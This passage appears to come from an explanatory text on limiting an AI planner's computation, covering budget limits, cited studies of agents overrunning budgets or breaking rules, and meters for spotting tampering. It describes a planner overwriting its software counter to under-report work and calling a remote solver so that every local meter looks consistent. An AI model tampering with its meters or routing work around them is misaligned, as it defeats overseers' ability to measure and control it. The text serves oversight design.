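Instead of penalizing computation, the firm could have another program stop the planner when it reaches a limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives its agents budgets for time and for calls to a language model, including the calls that run the agent itself. The surrounding software stops the agent when either runs out. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the agent receives an update after each tenth of its budget and, once nine tenths are gone, an instruction to finish. If it doesn't finish in time, the system submits its most recent answer, which may not be the one the agent would have chosen.

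A limit must use the right unit. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, also tested several safeguards. With a limit of 20 steps, usage ranged from 118% to 881% of the budget, because steps vary widely in how much they use. A safer method is to estimate each call's usage in advance and refuse any call that the remaining budget doesn't cover. This works only if the estimates are good, and one version with rough estimates still reached 168% of the budget.

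A limit works even on an agent whose objective ignores computation or that has found a flaw in its objective. But it gives the agent no reason to use less computation than the limit allows. With a limit of 10^16 operations and no penalty, the planner would choose the full search, because a route worth 1 is better than one worth 0.9.

A limit doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to tamper either. With a limit of 10^14 operations, the planner could finish its full search only by making the reading too low, which would gain it 0.1. The diagram now has the path plan → reading → time of stopping → route → utility. A limit too high for the planner to reach removes this incentive but hardly restricts the search. The firm could use a penalty to encourage the planner to search less, and set a higher limit in case the penalty fails.

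More time can also give an agent more opportunities to cheat. *InferenceBench* gave three Claude models up to eight hours, and the two stronger ones scored slightly worse with four or eight hours than with two, partly because more of their runs failed or broke the rules.

### Hardware counters and energy use

A second meter can expose tampering if the planner can't easily falsify both in the same way. The usual meter is a software counter, which can record which program performed each operation and which search it was part of. But the counter runs on the same machine as the planner, so a planner with enough access can change it.

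Many processors also contain hardware counters, circuits that count events such as completed instructions. Overwriting a number in the software counter's memory doesn't affect them. But privileged software usually controls what they count and when they start, so a planner that gained control of the operating system could interfere with them too. Their counts also don't show whether an instruction served the route search or something else.

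A power meter on the machine's supply cable is harder to reach from inside the machine. Suppose each operation uses 10^−11 joules, the machine draws 100 watts when idle, and the full search performs 10^15 operations in 100 seconds. The search uses 10,000 joules and the idle draw adds another 10,000, so the meter will show 20,000. If the counter shows only 10^12 operations, the expected total is about 10,010 joules, and even a meter with an error of 5% would reveal the discrepancy. It wouldn't reveal 10^13 hidden operations, which use only 100 joules. It also couldn't show which program was responsible if several were running, or give an exact operation count, because different operations use different amounts of energy.

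Physical limits provide another check. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which a chip could possibly finish a task:

Minimum time = the larger of (operations needed ÷ operations per second) and (data to move ÷ data moved per second)

If a program appears to finish sooner than its hardware allows, evaluators investigate. A similar calculation would have shown that the server in *InferenceBench* could not have been generating tokens as fast as it appeared to. Its language model had about 7 billion parameters, so it needed roughly 1.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Producing 118 million tokens per second would take about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly a thousand times what its chip could perform.

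This check is less useful for the planner, because it requires knowing how many operations a task needs. Nobody knows the minimum for finding a good route, and a low reading could mean the planner found a shortcut. Even for GPU programs, Lin and colleagues treat a running time that appears impossibly short only as a reason to investigate, since their calculation ignores shortcuts that depend on the data.

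The table shows what three working meters on the planner's machine would report if the planner had overwritten only the software counter, and what they would report if it had called the solver.

| | Full search, no tampering | Full search, software counter overwritten | Remote solver called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software counter | 10^15 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| Hardware counter | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^12 |
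| Energy used above idle | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 10 joules |
| Operations performed on both machines | 10^15 | 10^15 | 1.001 × 10^15 |

When the planner overwrites the counter, the meters' readings differ, so an engineer can detect the tampering. When the planner calls the solver, all three readings match and are accurate for the machine they measure. A power meter at the solver's end would record the missing 10,000 joules, but the firm would install one there only if it had already decided to count the solver's operations.
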